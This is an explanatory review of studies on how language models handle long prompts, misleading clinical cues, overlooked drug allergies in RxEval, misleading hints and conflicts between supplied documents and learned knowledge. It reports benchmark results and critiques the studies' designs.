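*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tested whether a long prompt makes a model do worse even when the model can still find the facts it needs. The researchers put the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with unrelated essays by Paul Graham in between. To check whether the model could find the facts, they asked it in a separate run to recite them and the question word for word.

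With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. A model that can repeat information from a long prompt therefore won't necessarily use it correctly.

To reduce distraction, the researchers replaced the essays with blank space. The two small open models still lost accuracy on every task, and they also lost accuracy when the facts came right before the question. Larger models lost less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and about 1 point on MMLU, and it still added up three numbers from a list perfectly. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K.

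These results do not show that length alone is the cause. Liu's results showed that blank space is not a neutral filler for every model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding 10,000 tokens of made-up words usually had little effect on average accuracy. Long prompts seem risky for small models from 2024, but there is much less evidence that length alone lowers the average accuracy of stronger models.

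As a remedy, the researchers also had the model recite the relevant facts, then started again with a short prompt containing only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, the other small model, on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. Even without essays, recitation raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the gain came from shortening the prompt. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a test with long documents.

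If the recitation in the method's first step leaves out a critical fact, the model no longer has that fact when it answers the question.

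## One misleading detail in a patient's history

A detail in a patient's history is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a random string of letters, because it can be true and medically important in general and still suggest the wrong diagnosis for this patient. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, Nadkarni and Omar measured how often one such detail changes the diagnosis models and clinicians choose.

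### One patient, two versions

In the study's main example, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days. The most likely diagnosis is an upper respiratory tract infection. Another version of the case adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which suggests malaria. Nadkarni and Omar still count the respiratory infection as the correct answer, because they judge malaria far less likely given all the details of the case.

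They wrote 100 of these pairs, which they call case families, about common complaints such as chest pain, headaches and skin problems. The cues were mostly details about travel, exposure, occupation or family history. Both versions of a case offer the same four diagnoses, including the one the cue suggests, so the options can't explain a change in the answers. Physicians on the team reviewed the cases and revised or removed any in which the cue might make the suggested diagnosis the most likely.

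The researchers gave all 100 families to 22 models, with the options in four different orders. The baseline prompt asked for "the single most probable diagnosis." They also recruited 47 clinicians, including 8 medical students. Each participant answered 24 cases, half of them with a cue. These cases came from 21 of the families, so the comparison between people and models covers only those 21.

### Clinicians and models on 21 case families

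The table shows the results on the 21 shared families with the baseline prompt, as percentages of answers. The frontier models are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest available when the researchers ran the test in June 2026.

| Group | Suggested diagnosis, no cue | Suggested diagnosis, with cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0 | 27.8 | 86.3 | 54.6 |
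| All models | 1.4 | 84.9 | 90.9 | 12.4 |
| Three frontier models | 0.1 | 59.4 | 99.1 | 39.0 |

The cue raised the share choosing the suggested diagnosis by about 26 percentage points among clinicians and 84 among models. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between these effects is 50 to 65 points. This interval accounts for the choice of clinicians and models, but not for the choice of case families, which matters a good deal.

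Every model chose the suggested diagnosis more often than the clinicians did. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 53.6%, compared with 92.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Google's small Gemma 4 26B chose the suggested diagnosis every time.

The clinicians' average depends heavily on who took part. The 12 participants in family medicine, who see many patients like these, chose the suggested diagnosis in 4.9% of the cases with a cue, compared with 41.7% for the medical students. The groups are small, and Nadkarni and Omar warn that differences in recruitment may explain the gaps between them.

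The models' stated confidence would not have alerted a user to their errors. The researchers ran an automatic text screen on 500 model outputs in each condition. It flagged 16.6% of outputs as wrong but highly confident when the case had no cue, and 40.2% when it had one. Of the outputs for cases with a cue, 59.4% mentioned the cue, but only 29.4% used any language about how common the illnesses are. These figures are rough because the screen only matches text patterns.

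### The other 79 case families

The models also answered the 79 families that the clinicians never saw, and the cue had a much weaker effect there. Nadkarni and Omar report results for the 21 shared families and for all 100. Every family contributed the same number of answers, so simple subtraction gives the results for the other 79. These are the figures for the three frontier models with the baseline prompt, in percent:

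| Case families | Suggested diagnosis, no cue | Suggested diagnosis, with cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 shared with clinicians | 0.1 | 59.4 | 99.1 | 39.0 |
| Other 79 (calculated) | 28.6 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 46.2 |
| All 100 | 22.6 | 50.7 | 65.2 | 44.7 |

In the 21 shared families, the cue lowered the frontier models' accuracy by 60 points, compared with 10 points in the other 79. The drop was smaller in those 79 partly because the models had less accuracy to lose, since they already chose the suggested diagnosis in 28.6% of cases without any cue. But among answers that were not already the suggested diagnosis, the cue still switched more to it in the shared families (about 59%) than in the others (28%). The contrast was similar in the panel of 20 models, which includes most of the weaker ones.

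The 21 families are therefore not typical of the 100, and the fall from 90.9% to 12.4% overstates a cue's effect on models across the whole set. Nobody knows how clinicians would have done on the other 79.

The low accuracy without a cue also raises doubts about the answer key. For the shared families, the clinicians provide an independent check, since they chose the intended diagnosis 86.3% of the time without a cue. For the other 79 families, only the study team reviewed the key, and three frontier models disagreed with it in 44% of their answers. The models may find those cases harder, but they seem unlikely to get so many common complaints wrong, so some of the official answers are probably open to dispute.

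### Three versions of the prompt

Nadkarni and Omar also tested two other system prompts. In the base-rate prompt, they told the model to prioritize common causes and the full presentation, and to treat vivid details such as travel, animal exposure, family history or occupation as "non-decisive unless they materially change the probability." In the rare-illness prompt, they described a risk-averse clinician who wants to avoid missing rare or serious diagnoses, and told the model to give substantial weight to unusual exposures and other salient cues.

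The percentages below are for the three frontier models on all 100 families. They are not comparable with the clinicians' results, which come from 21 families.

| Prompt | Suggested diagnosis, no cue | Suggested diagnosis, with cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.6 | 50.7 | 65.2 | 44.7 |
| Base-rate | 15.9 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 68.5 |
| Rare-illness | 42.2 | 73.5 | 42.7 | 23.5 |

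The base-rate prompt halved the share of answers that followed the cue. It worked best with Claude Opus 4.8, where the cue no longer lowered accuracy (75.0% with the cue and 74.8% without it). Gemini 3.1 Pro still chose the suggested diagnosis in 32.8% of cases with a cue. In the 20-model panel, the base-rate prompt lowered the rate of following the cue from 57.9% to 35.1%, and the rare-illness prompt raised it to 75.1%.

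Some of this improvement is unrelated to the cue. The base-rate prompt raised accuracy by 7.6 points even in cases without a cue, probably because the researchers chose the correct answers according to how common each illness is, and the prompt instructs the model to favor common illnesses. The prompt also names the kinds of detail that the researchers had used as cues, which a developer couldn't do without knowing in advance what would mislead the model.

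The rare-illness result shows that a sentence or two in the system prompt, which the user of a medical application may never see, can change a frontier model's diagnosis of the same patient. It isn't really evidence that the prompt made the models worse at diagnosis. The prompt asks the model to be cautious and leaves out the request for the most probable diagnosis, so a model that answered "malaria" was following its instructions, but the scoring counted that answer as an error.

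### The most probable diagnosis and the one to rule out

A doctor who sees the man back from Nigeria has to decide what to do next, and the most probable diagnosis doesn't settle that. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that among young men with a fever and cough who have not traveled, there is one case of malaria for every 100,000 respiratory infections, and that a recent trip to Nigeria multiplies the odds of malaria by 5,000. The new odds are

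$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 5{,}000 = \frac{1}{20}$$

A respiratory infection is still 20 times as likely as malaria, so it remains the right answer to the study's question. But about 48 of 1,000 such travelers would have malaria, and the form common in Nigeria can kill within days without treatment. Doctors therefore test feverish travelers for malaria even when they expect to find an ordinary virus.

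None of the four options lets a model answer "probably a virus, but test for malaria today." With these numbers, a model that always chose the respiratory infection would be right about 95% of the time, but a clinic that used its answers to decide whom to test would miss all 48 cases of malaria. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a system for sorting patients by urgency should respond to dangerous diagnoses, not just probable ones.

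An extra option might not be enough to fix this, because models often fail to recognize when they have too little information to decide. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a test in which researchers cut a patient's history to 20% of its original information. The rate at which the model recognized that it couldn't decide yet rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

The clinicians' errors don't seem to come from caution. Whenever clinicians chose the suggested diagnosis, the form recorded a reason. In cases with a cue, they chose it 157 times, but only twice to rule out a serious illness. They chose it 96 times because they had anchored on a detail of the case, and 52 times because they judged it the most probable diagnosis. Those 52 answers could be mistakes about how common an illness is or reasonable disagreements with the answer key.

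The exam format may also exaggerate the effect of a cue. A trip to Nigeria rarely appears in an exam question unless it matters, and models have presumably learned from many such questions. A real patient record contains dozens of incidental details, so any one of them may affect a model's answer less. The study did not test longer records.

### Reasoning and the opposite error

Nadkarni and Omar turned reasoning off to keep the settings the same for all models, and capped output at 512 tokens. The rates might be lower for a model that reasons first, since even a low reasoning setting made GPT-5.4 much less sensitive to made-up words. But reasoning doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), misleading context still often led GPT-5.4 to a wrong answer at medium reasoning effort, though that context was false,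 not just misleading.

It's also doubtful that reasoning was off for every model, because Zhang and colleagues reported that users can't switch it off in gpt-oss-120b or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With a cue, gpt-oss-120b chose the suggested diagnosis less often than most models (69.8%), and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it more often than most (95.2%), so these two results don't indicate whether reasoning would make that choice more or less likely.

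A bigger gap is that the study has no cases in which the cue makes the suggested diagnosis correct, so a prompt that made models ignore every mention of travel would get an excellent score. Researchers would also need cases of travelers whose symptoms do point to malaria to tell whether the base-rate prompt improves judgment or just makes models less responsive to details.

Models also make the opposite error. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. For each pair, they took a typical case of one disease and replaced only the few findings that distinguish it from a similar disease, so that the similar disease became the correct diagnosis. They mainly measured how often a model that diagnosed the original case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered one.

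GPT-5 did this in 51.9% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did it in 46.1%. Of the cases GPT-5 had diagnosed correctly, it switched to the right new diagnosis in 29% and gave a third answer in the remaining 19%.

These cases are unusually hard. Chen and colleagues chose patients whose two leading diseases had almost the same probability in the original dataset, and GPT-5 diagnosed only 54.3% of the unaltered cases correctly. A language model also rewrote the findings, although four physicians approved 96.1% of the 1,500 pairs they checked. The percentages will probably be lower in ordinary practice.

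Still, the two studies together make it hard to argue that models simply give too much weight to single details. Models wrongly changed the diagnosis on the Mount Sinai cases, but failed to change it when they should have on the MedEinst cases. Telling a model to discount vivid details could reduce the first error but increase the second. A more elaborate method, in which Qwen3-32B checked the evidence for and against each candidate disease and consulted solved cases, lowered the rate of unchanged diagnoses from 43.5% to 33.8%.

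### True but misleading hints outside medicine

Misleading details have a similar effect on answers to general-knowledge questions. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, written in Farsi and English. Each question has a misleading hint and an explanation that supports the correct answer. One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland. The hint correctly states that he married a German student in 1931, but she was his second wife.

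The table shows averages over the nine models, in percent.

| Added text | Correct, English | Correct, Farsi | Hinted answer, English | Hinted answer, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 22.1 |
| Correct explanation | 96.8 | 96.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Misleading hint | 22.8 | 24.7 | 67.1 | 65.7 |

Shafiei and colleagues report that the hints lowered accuracy by 25%. They mean 25 percentage points, so the models lost about half of their original accuracy. GPT-4o's Farsi baseline is identical to its English result with hints, which is probably a copying error, so the English figures are safer to use.

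The test conditions made the hints more likely to mislead. Without them, the models got fewer than half of the questions right, and someone who knows nothing about Jamalzadeh's marriages might also choose Germany after reading the hint. The prompt introduced the hint with "Here is a piece of information," which implies that it is useful. The annotators had also rewritten any hints that weren't misleading enough.

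The models often followed hints that they didn't rate as true. When asked separately whether each English hint was true, Mistral's model answered "true" for only 11.4%, yet the hints raised its choice of the hinted answer from 23.3% to 68.6%. On average, the models changed their answers more often after hints they had rated false or uncertain than after hints they had rated true. This may be because hints have the most influence on subjects a model has little information about.

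In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any added text, so that ignorance would not explain its errors. They then added a true fact about the wrong year, place or person. For example, a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015 might come with the wage for 2016. Across six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all without reasoning, the fact led to the matching wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, compared with 75.4% for a false statement supporting the same answer. OLMo-2-13B raised the 29.3% average considerably, with a rate of 72.8%, while the other five models ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%.

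In a separate test on 200 of the questions, the models identified the fact as inapplicable in only 62.4% of cases, even though it always included its year, place or subject. Noticing the mismatch helped, but the fact still led the models to the wrong answer in 20.3% of the cases where they noticed it.

Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the models to use only context that applies to the question and otherwise to choose "insufficient information." This cut the rate of misled answers from 29.3% to 15.1%, but mostly because the models chose "insufficient information" instead of answering. The share of correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The models were following the instruction, since no applicable context was present, but they declined many questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

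Adding the right fact worked much better. When the prompt contained both the misleading fact and the correct one, the models chose the misleading answer in 0.9% of cases and the correct answer in 98.8%. In *TruthTrap*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o also stayed above 98% in English when given both the explanation and the hint. But DeepSeek-V3 fell from 98.5% with the explanation alone to 81.8% with both, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 92.9% to 57.3%. A misleading detail can therefore still reduce some models' accuracy when the correct answer is in the same prompt.

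## A drug allergy that is in the record but missed

A model can also overlook a detail that should decide its answer. *RxEval* (May 2026) counted how often two models chose a drug from the patient's own allergy list. It then repeated the list at the end of the prompt, and most of these errors disappeared.

### How RxEval builds and scores its questions

The 1,547 questions come from the hospital records of 584 patients in MIMIC-IV, a US research database. Each question is based on a moment when a doctor ordered new medication and asks which of the listed drugs suit the patient. The prompt starts with a patient profile, which gives the allergies in its first few lines. It then gives a timeline of test results, scans and earlier prescriptions, followed by the options. Half of the prompts are longer than 3,111 tokens, and a few exceed 100,000.

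The right options are the drugs the doctor ordered. To create the wrong ones, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 models write out the reasoning behind each order and then change that reasoning. In one example, the doctor ordered levofloxacin for a patient with pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and kidney failure. Without the step about the allergy, the reasoning leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate, a penicillin, so that drug becomes a wrong option. A final check rejects any option that is wrong for every patient with the condition. A physician who reviewed 95 of the wrong options judged 96.8% clearly inappropriate and the rest debatable.

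An average question has seven options, two of them right, and the model can choose as many as it likes. The main score combines precision $P$, the share of chosen options that are right, with recall $R$, the share of right options that the model chose:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a model chooses both levofloxacin and amoxicillin-clavulanate for the pneumonia patient, its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.67. It would get the same score if the extra drug were useless but harmless, so the score does not show how often a model makes a dangerous choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, 77.1 out of 100. GPT-5 chose exactly the right set of drugs more often than any other model, but on only 48.7% of questions.

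### How often the models chose a listed allergen

Gemini 3 Flash chose a drug listed in the patient's allergy field in 70 of the 1,547 questions (4.5%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 67 (4.3%). The researchers give no counts for the other models, but GPT-5.4 made at least one such error, choosing enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy.

These percentages understate the risk for patients with allergies, because many questions presumably offered no drug that the patient was allergic to. The researchers don't report how many did. If 350 did, for example, Gemini 3 Flash would have chosen the allergen in 20% of them. But the questions deliberately include tempting wrong options, so the rate in ordinary prescribing could be lower.

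Some of these choices may also have been reasonable. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which describes a dataset drawn from the same hospital's notes, points out that recorded penicillin allergies are often inaccurate. A doctor who doubted an old entry might have ordered the drug anyway. The test would then count the drug as a correct option even though choosing it looks like an allergy error.

### Repeating the allergy list

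The researchers ran the 137 questions again with the allergy list copied word for word to the end of the prompt, just before the answer field.

| Model | Allergy errors | Gone after repetition | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 59 (84.3%) | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 58 (86.6%) | 9 |
| Both | 137 | 117 (85.4%) | 20 |

At this rate, repeating the list would leave 146 of every 1,000 such errors in place, though with only 137 cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 215. Across all the questions, the two models' allergy errors would fall from 44 per 1,000 to 6 or 7, provided that the repetition caused no new ones. That is a large improvement, but it's not enough to rely on when missing an allergy can kill a patient.

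The test could not show whether repeating the allergy list causes new errors, because the researchers repeated it only in questions where the model had already failed. A model reminded of a penicillin allergy might start avoiding other antibiotics that are safe for the patient. Gemini 3 Flash made no allergy error on 1,477 questions. If repeating the list worsened its answers on more than 59 of those (4%), it would worsen more answers than it corrected. Repetition might still be worthwhile even then, since an allergic reaction can do far more harm than a second-choice antibiotic.

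The 117 cases may still include wrong answers. The researchers counted an error as fixed if the model no longer chose any drug on the allergy list, even if the new answer left out a drug the patient needed.

### Attention or knowledge

The researchers conclude that the models mostly failed to attend to the allergy field and did not lack knowledge of which drugs the patient had to avoid. They argue that the copied list contains nothing new. An entry such as "Penicillins (rash)" doesn't include the fact that amoxicillin-clavulanate is a penicillin, so if the model drops that drug after seeing the entry again, it probably already knew the connection.

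This is good evidence that the model didn't lack the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that it failed to attend to the allergy. The copied list is closer to the answer and lets the model process the allergy a second time. Its position also suggests that allergies matter to this question, which might help a model that had registered the allergy but given it too little weight. The researchers could have separated these explanations by moving the list instead of copying it, or by repeating a different part of the profile, but they report neither test.

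The order of the prompt may also matter. The allergy field comes before the options, but the copy comes after them, so the model can process "penicillins" in light of the amoxicillin-clavulanate it has just read. This would fit Leviathan and colleagues' finding that repeating the prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question, because in that order the model first reads the options without knowing the question.

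### The missing control

The researchers chose these 137 questions because the models had made errors on them, so the models would probably have avoided the error on some if given the same prompt again. The paper reports no such control. Suppose a model makes an allergy error on 50 questions every time and on another 40 half the time. It will make about 70 errors in the first run. If it answers those 70 questions again with the same prompt, it will avoid the error on about 10.

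The researchers set the temperature to 0, but a model's answers can still vary between runs at that setting. When Zhang and Zhang repeated mathematics questions at temperature 0, 78 of 960 answers (8%) switched between right and wrong. Repeated answers varied more in Normand, Borsi and colleagues' study of medication reviews, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). When the model at first found no problem with a patient's medication, it found one in 37% of repeat runs.

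Neither figure measures how often an allergy error disappears on a plain re-run, but they give a rough range. If a re-run alone fixed 8% of the errors, the repeated list would account for about 77 of the 85 percentage points. If it fixed 37%, the list would account for about 48. Repeating the list therefore probably accounts for most of the corrections, but 85.4% likely overstates its effect.

### Where a fact is in the prompt

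The researchers suspect that the models overlooked the allergy field because it came early in a long prompt. The best-known finding of this kind is from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used a document less well when it was in the middle of the prompt than at either end. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points. A 2025 paper by Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, also titled *Lost in the Middle*, attributes the pattern to training. Some training tasks require information from much earlier in the text and others mostly need what came last, so a model trained on both learns to favor the two ends.

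The effect of position is much smaller in newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst positions ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Reasoning made accuracy more even across positions. However, the other 19 documents were chosen at random, whereas everything in a patient's record is about the same patient.

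Position can still matter a great deal when the surrounding text resembles the task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem among other problems and tested whether models could solve it. They also tried adding a second copy, either in the middle or at the end. These are some of the results with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, in percent correct:

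| Model | At the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 68 | 100 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 86 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 84 | 98 |

Adding a copy of the problem at the end restored accuracy in all nine models tested, while adding one in the middle usually helped less. With 64,000 tokens, a copy at the end fully restored accuracy in only two of the four older models tested at that length. Qwen 2.5-7B reached 84%, compared with 94% when the problem appeared only at the end.

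Part of this effect may come from confusion about which problem to solve. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a neighboring problem. When the surrounding text was unrelated news and encyclopedia articles, the problem's position made little difference for most of these models. The researchers warn that adding a copy of the problem at the end changes several things at once, so their test doesn't identify the cause or provide a practical fix.

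None of this fully explains the allergy errors. The allergy field is near the start of the prompt, where models usually find facts more easily than in the middle. If distance from the answer were the main cause, allergy errors should become more common as the timeline gets longer. *RxEval* reports lower overall scores later in a hospital stay, when timelines are longer, but does not break down the allergy errors this way.

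Models may still use information in the middle of a prompt less reliably when tasks are less artificial. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that models using long histories of a person's activity were less reliable when the relevant evidence fell between the earliest and most recent entries. The paper notes that this test was not fully controlled, because early preferences often come up again later.

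### What to repeat

Repeating the question alone does little. In Sagi Shaier's *Asking Again and Again* (2024), it neither improved nor worsened answers on three sets of reading and factual questions. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about images. Repeating only the question raised average scores by 0.3 points, while repeating the image and the question together raised them by 0.8.

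Repeating an instruction can make a response look more careful without making it more accurate. In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) asked seven models 300 medical questions, with instructions to work through eight headings such as the facts and the best alternative. A second copy of the instructions raised the share of responses that passed all eight checks from 90.2% to 93.2%. Average accuracy was 60.21% with one copy or two, but the second copy improved results in 170 combinations of model and question and worsened them in 171.

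The repeated allergy list probably worked better because it put the decisive fact next to the decision. But the developer has to know in advance which fact will be decisive. In another *RxEval* question, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose concentrated sugar solution for a patient whose blood sugar was already high, an error that a second copy of the allergy list would not have prevented. A developer who repeated every fact that might matter would repeat most of the record.

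### Medication reviews in the NHS

In the medication review study, Normand and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients in northwest England. The model looked for problems with each patient's medication and proposed a remedy, and an experienced clinician checked its work. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. But it was completely right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), either by getting both the problems and the remedy right or by correctly finding no problem.

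The researchers sorted the 178 failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Acting with too little information | 51 |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 |
| Factual error | 25 |

The first four causes, which the researchers group as failures to apply context, account for 153 failures (86%). Factual errors account for the remaining 14%. In one of these, the model treated a heart drug as if it contained an opioid.

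In one failure to apply context, the model misjudged the prescriptions of a woman taking two strengths of ramipril, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, because no single tablet provides her dose of 3.75 mg. The system prompt stated that doctors commonly combine prescriptions in this way, but the model treated the second one as a mistake and recommended stopping it. It often made this error with other patients. The researchers did not test the prompt without the explanation, so the explanation may have prevented some of these errors, but it did not prevent them all.

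The 86% figure does not measure how often the model overlooked facts in its prompt. Some of the context was missing because the records contained only coded entries, without doctors' free-text notes. For example, the model recommended restarting four heart drugs for a frail 80-year-old woman, but her record did not include her goals of care. The prompt also pushed the model to recommend specific actions, which may have made it overconfident. A single clinician judged all the cases after seeing the model's output, which probably made the judgments more favorable to the model.

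More reasoning didn't solve the problem. On an automatic score from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.426 with low reasoning effort, 0.459 with medium and 0.435 with high.

### Checking allergies with ordinary software

Matching a drug against an allergy list doesn't require a language model. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes how record systems in richer countries store allergies in a structured form and show an alert when someone orders a conflicting drug. The software needs a table of drug families, so that a heparin allergy also triggers an alert for enoxaparin. It then makes the same comparison every time, wherever the allergy appears in the record.

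*RxEval* must have compared the chosen drugs with the allergy field in a similar way to count the 137 errors. A developer could run that check on every answer before a doctor sees it, whether or not the prompt repeats the allergy list.

The check can only catch allergies that are on the list. MIMIC has no ready-made allergy table, so the researchers had GPT-5 extract the allergies from clinical notes. If it missed one, that allergy would be missing from what both the prescribing model and the software had to work with. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and clinicians override the large majority of drug-allergy alerts.

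Software rules work less well for risks that doctors record only in their notes. In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026), a rule-based system found none of the real risks for groups such as frail older people and patients with poor kidney function. A method that also interpreted the notes found most of them.

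## Supplied facts that contradict what the model learned

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a document in the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. The model can answer from the document or from its training, and either answer can be wrong.

### Two conflicts with opposite answers

Suppose a model has learned that a healthy adult can take up to 4 g of acetaminophen (paracetamol) a day, but a patient's record gives a limit of 2 g because the patient has liver disease. The model should follow the record, since 4 g could harm the patient. If a leaflet instead gives the limit for healthy adults as 8 g because of a printing error, the model should keep to 4 g, since taking 8 g could cause liver failure.

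Both documents differ from the learned figure by a factor of two, so the size of the disagreement doesn't settle which is right. Other clues might, such as the record being about one patient and giving a reason, or the leaflet contradicting every other leaflet. Dates also matter, because a model can't have learned about a guideline published after its training data ends.

### Altered facts in ClashEval

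*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models make each error. GPT-4o wrote nearly 1,300 questions from drug reference pages, news reports, Olympic records and Wikipedia articles. Six models answered each question from memory, then again with the source text, which was either intact or contained an altered answer. To alter the answers, the researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names to three degrees, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

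Correct documents raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1% overall, and from 8.8% to 97.1% on recent news. The table shows percentages and covers only the conflicts in which either the model's own answer or the document was right.

| Model | Adopted the document's error | Kept its own error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 7.4 |
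| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 5.7 |

Models adopted an altered fact less often the further it was from the truth. They also followed the document less often when they were confident in their own answer. The researchers measured this confidence by the probability of the answer's tokens. For each 10-point increase in confidence, models followed the document 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. Both tendencies are sensible, but they give the least protection against small errors, such as a dose that is 20% too high.

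When four more documents on similar subjects were added, GPT-4o adopted the false version 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. The added documents also made correct documents less useful, especially to Claude Opus, whose accuracy when given a correct document fell from 93.9% to 84.3%.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 still almost always follow a sentence that contradicts what they learned if nothing else in the prompt opposes it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false statement, such as the wrong director of a film, before a question about that fact. Across 450 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

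These rates don't show that the models believed the sentence. They may have answered as if the prompt were a reading exercise, as a person might when given "The director is David Nutter. Who is the director?" The test also included questions that the models couldn't answer correctly from memory.

The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already answered the question and the user then presented the sentence as a new source contradicting their answer. Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. In this version, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the least popular subjects and 53.8% of the most popular.

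Popularity may matter less for facts that change or are open to dispute. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents influence models least on these facts. For changing facts, that is the opposite of what users need, because a recent document is especially likely to be right. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect, but tested mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film.

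### Missing, inconsistent and false information

Some applications need the model to follow the document even when it is false, for example to report what a contract or a novel says. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,900 questions and 18 models. The prompt told the models to use only the context, so an answer from memory counted as an error.

About 1,000 of the questions came from school science tests and were paired with invented passages that supported a wrong answer. One passage claimed that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage, but when given the invented passages, it gave the answer they supported only 47.5% of the time. People could find that answer in 95% of a sample of the passages.

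GPT-4o adopted false facts more often than this in ClashEval, where it was less confident about the subject. Nearly all models have learned why wood floats, but few have reliably learned an Olympic rowing record. The two results fit the pattern that confidence and plausibility affect whether a model follows a document. They also mean that the same model can rely on documents too much for one purpose and too little for another.

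For another 2,400 questions, the researchers removed the answer from the passage and told the models to respond "unknown" if the information was missing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 62.1% correct, and GPT-4o scored 59.7%. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the original passages but recognized only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones.

The remaining 1,500 questions came with two passages that gave different answers, and the correct response was "conflict." Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.4% and GPT-4o 93.2%, but the three Phi-3 models averaged 5.8%. Strong models can therefore be much better at detecting that two passages contradict each other than that a fact is missing.

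### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (*Task Matters*, 2026) kept the conflict the same and varied the task. They first identified what each model consistently believed, such as that flying boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then wrote passages that agreed with this belief, contradicted it plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves) or contradicted it absurdly (aliens made them at a dance party).

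Conflict between a passage and what the model had learned made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage, but it mattered much more when they had to answer from a particular source. When GPT-5.2 was told to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it was told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. In both cases, GPT-5.2 sometimes used the source it had been told not to use.

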